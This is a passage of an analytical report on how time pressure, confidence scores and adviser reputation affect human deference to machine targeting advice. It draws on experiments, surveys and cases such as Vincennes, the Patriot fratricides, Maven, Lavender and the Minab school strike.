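Reliance rose in every row, but not always because people deferred more. In the face task, hurried people made more mistakes on their first answer and so disagreed with the system more often. By a rough calculation from the published figures, people disagreed with it on about 36% of pairs after two seconds and 32% after ten. They deferred to the system in just under half of those cases at either speed. Hurried people were not clearly more likely to accept the system's errors, but it made only two errors at each speed, too few for a good test.

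The pathologists' results are also ambiguous. The AI turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. Those errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19. But the measure of reliance counts any movement away from the first estimate, in either direction, and some of that movement may occur only because hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next.

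The puzzles provide the clearest evidence that people deferred to the advice, and only when the advice came first. Half of the flawed advice in the puzzles recommended a medicine that would have worked, so accepting it was a less serious error than mistaking a friend for an enemy. In an earlier experiment, the researchers switched the timer on and off for the same people and found no significant increase in reliance on flawed advice under time pressure. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed. Crews who train only under time pressure might likewise keep rushing when they have time to look again.

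### When haste does not produce deference

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people in a laboratory screening task an aid that was right 85% of the time and found no sign that they relied on it more under time pressure. People were more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to rely on it. The researchers also suggest that earlier experiments set time limits so tight that people had to rely on their aids.

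The timing of the advice may matter more than the deadline. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. The shorter limit harmed performance when people saw the advice before inspecting the image. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people who worked without an aid. But people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

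People can also stick with their own first answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) limited the time people had at different stages of a decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to look before answering did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to revise an answer usually reduced it. A commander who has already called a track hostile may therefore ignore a late warning that the software's confidence is low.

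Asking operators to give their own answer before they see the advice slows them down. In the timed puzzles, people took 55 seconds when they answered first and 41 seconds when the advice was there from the start. An image analyst may have time for this, but a gunner facing a vehicle that is about to fire probably does not.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* used a similar uncrewed-vehicle task with limits of 25 and 12 seconds. The shorter limit made people less accurate. A display that revealed more about the advice helped overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

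### Whether anyone looks at the score

Hurried people plausibly use only the crudest part of a display, but there is little direct evidence for this. Atoyan and colleagues cite research in which people used a less important cue because it stood out more. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that people searched simulated medical images less when they were hurried and when they had an aid. People who search an image less may well also skip a small percentage beside it.

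A low confidence score may also need time to have an effect. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, low displayed confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer to make a diagnosis. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more AI advice, both correct and incorrect. If doubt helps mainly by slowing people down, a deadline removes much of the benefit. However, the people who deliberated longer may have doubted the advice from the start.

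Eye tracking could show whether operators look at a confidence score, but the military evidence concerns other information. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tracked the gaze of 25 military students who protected a simulated convoy. The screen highlighted any change that a student had overlooked for three seconds. This improved performance, even though 88% of the students did not notice the cues. Operators could therefore be wrong when asked whether they used a confidence display. Longer and more frequent looks at critical areas were associated with worse performance, so a long look at a score might mean that the score is hard to understand.

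A visible score could have been useful in the face-matching experiment. The system calculated a similarity value for each pair and labelled the pair "same" at 0.4 or above, but people saw only the verdict. The researchers created the system's six errors by reversing its verdict on pairs with values between 0.28 and 0.47. A "doubtful" grade for values near the threshold could have flagged all six. It is unknown whether people would have used it after a two-second look.

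Direct tests with weapon operators are missing. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions. Participants used the automation more often when hurried, but how they solved the problem did not clearly change, and using a tool more often does not show that they trusted its answers. Apart from the timed aircraft task in the next section, the other experiments used puzzles, faces, luggage, medical images or simulated drones.

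A proper test would track the eyes of gunners or air defence crews as they viewed the same targets for three seconds and for fifteen, with a bare label, a coloured grade or a percentage. If time pressure makes crews defer to the machine, they will accept low-scoring advice almost as readily as high-scoring advice. If they fall back on their own first impressions, they will resist advice whatever its score. If they see only the crudest part of the display, they will act on the colour and ignore the percentage.

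## Survey experiments on machine advice about targets

Gunners and air defence crews are hard to recruit for experiments, but researchers can use surveys to show simulated targets to thousands of people and vary the information they give about the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

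### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants judged from an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds, in which some features were partly or completely hidden. They answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and then kept or changed their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

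The researchers described the "high-confidence" advisers as extensively tested and trained, rather than giving a score for the aircraft, and described the "low-confidence" ones as "still undergoing testing". They decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their yes-or-no answer about half the time, which means they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching only slightly, by about 1.7 percentage points for an AI adviser and 1.6 for a human one. For AI advice, the description mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than most.

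Switching also varied with how much people knew about AI. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know a little and overestimate what they know. But half the advice was right, so a high switching rate is not in itself a sign of bias.

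### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases with a high-confidence adviser and 4.6% with a low-confidence one. The matched public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets changed their answer about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%).

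These rates come from the paper's text, which puts overall switching at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. Its summary tables give 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference. Cadets switched less than the public in both sets of figures, but the discrepancy makes the absolute rates uncertain.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets did respond sensibly to the description they read, but it was unrelated to accuracy, so paying attention to it could not improve their answers.

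### Two ways to count an error

The researchers also counted how often participants followed wrong AI advice and how often they failed to follow correct advice. The counts cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from these counts.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
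| Followed wrong advice, model estimate for trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of trials where the advice was correct | about 89% | about 90% |

The first two rows count the same mistakes as percentages of different sets of trials. The analysis covered 516 trials by cadets and 1,592 by the public, which is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. About half of those trials had correct advice, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Leaving them out roughly doubles both percentages. The figures of 8.3% and 18.2% are the relevant ones for judging how dangerous a wrong recommendation is.

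Kahn and colleagues call the failure to follow correct advice "algorithm aversion". They conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than following wrong advice. The counts do not support this. "Following" meant switching to the adviser's answer, so participants who were already right when the AI agreed with them seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. That would explain why nine in ten pieces of correct advice appear to have been rejected.

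A fairer measure would include only people whose first answer was wrong. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the cadets rejected about half of the corrections and the public about four fifths. Practice was untimed, so these estimates are very rough. They do show that two groups can have the same score on the published measure but differ a good deal in how often they reject corrections.

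### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's efforts to prepare cadets for AI "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues also favour training as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it.

The two groups differed in much besides training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into everyday use. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI. That is true of the first answer, but their own theory holds that knowledge of AI changes how people use the advice. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, so they may have been the more conscientious ones.

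The difference in skill could produce the cadets' selectivity without any training in AI. Guessing would get 50% of the practice aircraft right, so the public, at 52%, could barely do the task. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree,

odds that the adviser is right = a/(1 − a) × (1 − p)/p.

Suppose also that people took "extensive testing" to mean the adviser is right 90% of the time, and "still undergoing testing" to mean 65%. The table shows the adviser's resulting chance of being right in a disagreement.

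| Person | Adviser believed to be right 90% of the time | Adviser believed to be right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cadet, right 77% of the time alone | 73% | 36% |
| Member of the public, right 52% of the time alone | 89% | 63% |

The cadet should defer to the first adviser and overrule the second. The member of the public should defer to both, so the difference between the advisers should not affect their decision. Real cadets and members of the public deferred less often than this, but the pattern was similar. It also appeared among members of the public in the nine-country survey, where people with the best practice results switched to high-confidence AI advice about 20% of the time and to low-confidence AI advice 16% of the time, while people with poor results switched at about the same rate for both.

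Some evidence suggests that skill does not fully explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. In a statistical model that adjusted for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 40% of the public's. Practice accuracy did not predict this error, but neither did AI background, the measure closest to what the cadets had studied. The cadets were also as reluctant to follow a human analyst as an AI, whereas lessons about AI should mainly change how people treat AI.

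One of Horowitz and Kahn's results does support teaching people about AI. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Testing the same cadets when they arrive at West Point and again before they graduate would be a much better way to measure the effect of teaching.

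The survey could cover at most one side of automation bias. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so nobody could make an error of omission, such as overlooking an enemy because the machine gave no alert. The answers also had no real consequences, and the cadets earned credit for finishing the survey whether or not they answered correctly.

### A robot that disagreed at random

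Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They told participants that they were directing an armed drone and showed them pictures of the harm a mistake could do to civilians, including children. In each of 12 trials, eight aerial images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

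| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the other online figures. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct. They reversed right answers less often than wrong ones, so the figure should have been above 45%. But the harm is also clear in the laboratory results. Because the robot disagreed in only half the trials, the loss of accuracy over all trials was about half that shown in the table.

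Participants would have found it hard to notice that the robot was unreliable, because they never learned the correct answers. Holbrook and colleagues think they might have noticed, since the robot disagreed with them half the time and had said that it could make mistakes. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with someone who was right 65% of the time in four or five trials out of 12, so six disagreements were no reason for suspicion. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and it was reasonable for anyone who believed that to defer to the robot. The experiment shows that people will hand over a decision about killing to a machine whose accuracy they cannot judge.

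How the robot presented its advice made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a machine showed its disagreement in a text box, which is closer to a targeting display.

The participants' own confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

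The researchers did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished and could not look at it again. They were not chosen for military experience.

### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

Military personnel asked to approve strikes have shown the opposite tendency. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 Israeli participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

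*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a survey experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

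A lower approval rate shows harmful aversion to the AI only if its information was as good as the officers' and people should have approved the strikes they turned down. Comparing the two sources also doesn't show how often people approve a strike when the AI is wrong, which is the error that matters most to civilians. A reader of Schneier's post reasonably wondered whether the personnel would have behaved the same way with no researchers watching.

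The Israeli and American results can be reconciled. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were unsure of their own answer and had only the robot's opinion to help them. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to authorise an attack based on information supplied to them. Both groups showed caution about killing. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy".

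People can also reject a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, even when they agreed with its suggestion. A project for the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations and concluded that they may not take an AI system's data into account at all. Displaying a higher confidence score for "launcher" would not address the objection of someone who thinks a program should have no say in the attack.

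### Reputation is not a score

A description of an adviser is a reputation cue. Like an overall reliability figure, it cannot help people tell which pieces of advice are wrong. These surveys show that such a cue can change decisions about targets even when it carries no information. The effect was tiny in the general public and larger among the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often after reading one sentence about testing.

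No participant in the aircraft surveys or the drone experiments saw a confidence score, so these results are not evidence for or against displaying one. A low score for one aircraft could prompt an operator to look again, but the surveys gave participants no chance to do so.

Operators of real systems will have both a system's reputation and its confidence scores to go on, and the two can conflict. In Spain and Bliss's radar task, calling the aid an "expert" led students to report more targets in poor images at the same score of 50%. A crew might likewise read 55% as "probably hostile" from a system with a good reputation and as "don't know" from an unfamiliar one. The aircraft survey could test this by adding a calibrated score to each piece of advice while still varying the description of the adviser.

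## What is known from systems in use

None of the people in those surveys saw a confidence score, and it is hard to find out whether operators of real targeting systems see one. Inquiries, military statements and press reports often explain what went wrong in a particular case but seldom describe the screen in detail.

### An airliner labelled "assumed enemy"

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapon control, showed the airliner as a symbol. The crew had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because it came from an airfield that both military and civilian aircraft used.

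According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending, and one also reported a military code. That code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from the airfield. After someone announced a possible F-14 fighter, others interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that report. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

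The ship's large display did not show altitude. The crew had to read it as a number on a smaller console and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly and received a civilian code, but it did not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had no machine identification to reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* therefore overstates what Aegis did when it presents the case as one of algorithm aversion, in which the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The crew did have a label indicating doubt, but they still became sure. Nobody can know whether a clearer sign of doubt, or an upward arrow beside the symbol, would have changed the outcome.

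### A missile symbol on the Patriot screen

US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired. They hit a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men aboard. On 2 April the system again reported a missile, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

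The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery found that the Patriot software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so its lack of reply to the battery's identification signal was weak evidence that it was hostile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The report describes a missile symbol but no measure of how well the track fitted the criteria. A track that barely met them would presumably have looked the same as one that met them easily.

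In its 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board likewise criticised the largely automatic way crews operated and trained, which taught them to trust the software. It also noted that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if the system recognised every missile and mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would still produce 0.4 false missile symbols for every true one, so only 71% of the symbols would be right. Crews who had trained mostly against simulated missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false symbols.

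### What Maven and Ukrainian software show

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main software that US forces use to find targets and plan strikes. In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the US said publicly for the first time that the system's algorithms had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars.

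CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes what users see. Computer-vision software finds possible targets in satellite images or drone video and marks them with a yellow box. On one screen, a user can check the label, select the target, compare the time, distance and fuel for the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and order the strike. The description draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, but it does not mention a confidence score or a threshold for drawing the box.

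*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data on Maven's reliability, published by Bloomberg in 2024. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A user who knew only the 60% figure would place far too much trust in identifications made through cloud.

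The same article gives a rare public comparison of confidence scores with outcomes. An experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the wrong training data. He gave these figures in a 2021 interview, and a test of one experimental program can't establish how well current software is calibrated. It does show that the overconfidence found in laboratory tests of neural networks has also occurred in a military program.

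Ukrainian forces use programs including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Public descriptions cover what data these programs combine, but not how confident a recommendation must be before it reaches a user. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike to an operator, who can reject a wrong target.

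### Two accounts of Lavender

The most detailed public claims about scores and cut-offs concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. The number depended on the cut-off, which commanders changed over time. According to the interviews, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

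The sources also said that the army had approved Lavender's widespread use after checking a sample of several hundred marked people and finding about 90% of them correctly identified. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. But a check made at one threshold does not measure accuracy among people the software marks after someone lowers that threshold.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli rules.

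In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later press investigation, they write that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. Their account disputes the early reports about how carefully people reviewed each target, but it is compatible with the claim that commanders set a threshold. It fits less well with the denial that Lavender predicts anything. Outsiders cannot determine how much independent checking took place without the ratings, the changes to the threshold and the records of each review.

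### When a score becomes a rule

A commander who sets a cut-off makes one decision for thousands of cases. Suppose software has rated the people in a district from 0 to 100, and a later check shows how many in each group were fighters. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cut-off | People marked | Fighters among them | Share correct | Share correct among those added by the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
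| 90 | 400 | 360 | 90% | – |
| 80 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 70% |
| 70 | 2,000 | 1,180 | 59% | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 1,000 people, 600 of whom are not fighters. A commander who looks only at the overall share would see that most of the marked people are still fighters. The last column is the one to compare with the threshold, which is set by how much harm each of the two errors does.

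An operator who sees only the names the system has marked may not know that the cut-off score has changed since yesterday, when it was 80. The operator still approves each case, but the commander has already decided how much doubt is acceptable by setting the cut-off. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional analyst whose software classifies anyone rated seven or more out of ten as an enemy. When a man scores exactly seven, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification.

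A cut-off can also determine whether a person checks the machine at all. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose such a system for the US Army. A commander sets a dial to the acceptable level of risk, and a controller combines that setting with the software's confidence in each detection. If both are high, the detection goes through without a second look at the image, and if both are low, people verify every step. A person always makes the final decision to fire.

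The controller lets a value belong partly to two categories, which avoids sharp boundaries. In the paper's example, a risk setting of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If maximum oversight counts as 1, moderate as 0.5 and minimum as 0, and the rules treat the two inputs evenly, the average is 0.5, or moderate oversight.

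Lowrance and colleagues want a separate risk dial because commanders would find it hard to translate the risk they will accept into a confidence threshold. A separate dial is sensible, but the design treats softmax scores as probabilities. That would be harmful with a program like Simpson's, which had 90% confidence but 25% accuracy. Of 1,000 detections, 750 would be wrong, and a commander with a high tolerance for risk would let most of those bypass the people meant to check the images. The officer at the last step might then assume that someone had already checked them.

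Showing operators only detections above a well-chosen confidence level can save time. Doug Matty, then director of the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, said in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* in 2021 that presenting the right information "at the appropriate level of confidence" had "actually accelerated the mission". Involving a person had not added much delay, because the software did not overload that person with false or improbable detections.

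Matty was describing a filter, although people often cite this sort of claim in support of displaying confidence. The software compared reports from several sensors, calculated how likely each contact was to be real and selected what to pass on. The plan also took surprise into account, so an ambiguous sighting of enemy commandos near a headquarters could reach a person even when a routine report with better evidence did not. Matty gave no times, error rates or count of the real targets withheld. A filter sped up the Apache crews in De Maio and Becker's simulator but kept some real targets off their screens.

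### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. US forces struck over 1,000 targets that day with Maven's help. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He did not discuss confidence scores or error rates.

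*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that quotes officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military, although a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main intelligence database. The officials also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, so the newsletter's headline overstates their findings.

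Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

The public record does not establish whether a recognition score played any part. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated information. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. Erfan's longer summary does not include that claim. Even if Maven recommended the site, it could have relied on the old database entry without any software classifying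 an image of the building. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

Reports suggest that staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, but it is no evidence of that if the software does not run the check. This matters for display design whether or not Maven showed a confidence score. Listing the checks the software had run, and the date of the newest image that somebody had compared with the record, would have addressed the problem more directly than a percentage. The new Palantir function creates a similar problem unless testers measure how many outdated records it misses and users know the result.

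### What officials require operators to understand

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its capabilities and limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. None of these provisions requires a developer to display a confidence score, test its calibration or tell operators where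 the cut-off is.

Congress has considered more specific rules. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. In Minab, the outdated database entry might have counted as such a source, so the rule would need to specify how recent and independent the source must be. The bill also exempts missile defence, although Patriot's friendly-fire cases are among the clearest examples of crews accepting a machine's wrong identification. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

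Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which includes Abraham's article on Lavender in the record. It lists five witnesses, from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. The list has no one from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to show what operators see.

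Their warning is consistent with the experiments. An operator who sees only a label and a box has little basis for rejecting a target, and a signature in the log does not show how much the operator knew. An approval can therefore formally satisfy the requirement to keep a human in the decision even when the operator had too little information for the review to do much good.

### What accident reports leave out

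Investigations start when something terrible happens, so accident reports contain mostly failures. Suppose a display marks 100 contacts as doubtful, and crews hold fire on 95 and shoot at five, three of which turn out to be friendly. Investigators would describe three crews who ignored a warning. Nobody would report on the 95 that crews left alone, even if most were friendly and the warning had saved them.

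Accident reports also cover some kinds of failure more than others. A strike on an airliner or a school attracts journalists and a formal inquiry, while a missile launcher that escapes because an operator distrusted a correct detection may go unreported. Reading only the reports would therefore make crews seem more inclined to trust machines than they are. The cadets who rarely changed their answers after advice suggest that people can also trust machines too little.

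Logs of operators' decisions could supply the missing cases. For each detection, the software could record the score, the cut-off, what the screen showed, whether the operator opened the image or asked for another, what the operator decided and how long that took. If operators accept 96% of detections scored 0.60 and 97% of those scored 0.95, they are barely using the score. Maven users already validate labels, so the Pentagon may hold some of this data.

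Cases close to a cut-off are especially useful for estimating how much a box on the display affects what operators do. With a threshold of 0.75, a vehicle scored 0.76 gets a box and one scored 0.74 does not, although the evidence for each is nearly the same. If operators act on 5% of the vehicles just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it, most of the difference must come from the box, provided that nothing else changes at 0.75. Analysts could make this estimate without withholding help from any operator.

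The logs would still have to be matched with what each object actually was, which militaries mostly learn for the targets they strike or investigate. To correct for this, they would have to follow up a random sample of all cases, including detections that operators rejected and those the software never displayed. That would be difficult in a war but feasible for image analysts, who can often keep watching a vehicle. Image analysis units could also show scores on a random half of their screens and compare analysts' decisions with and without them.
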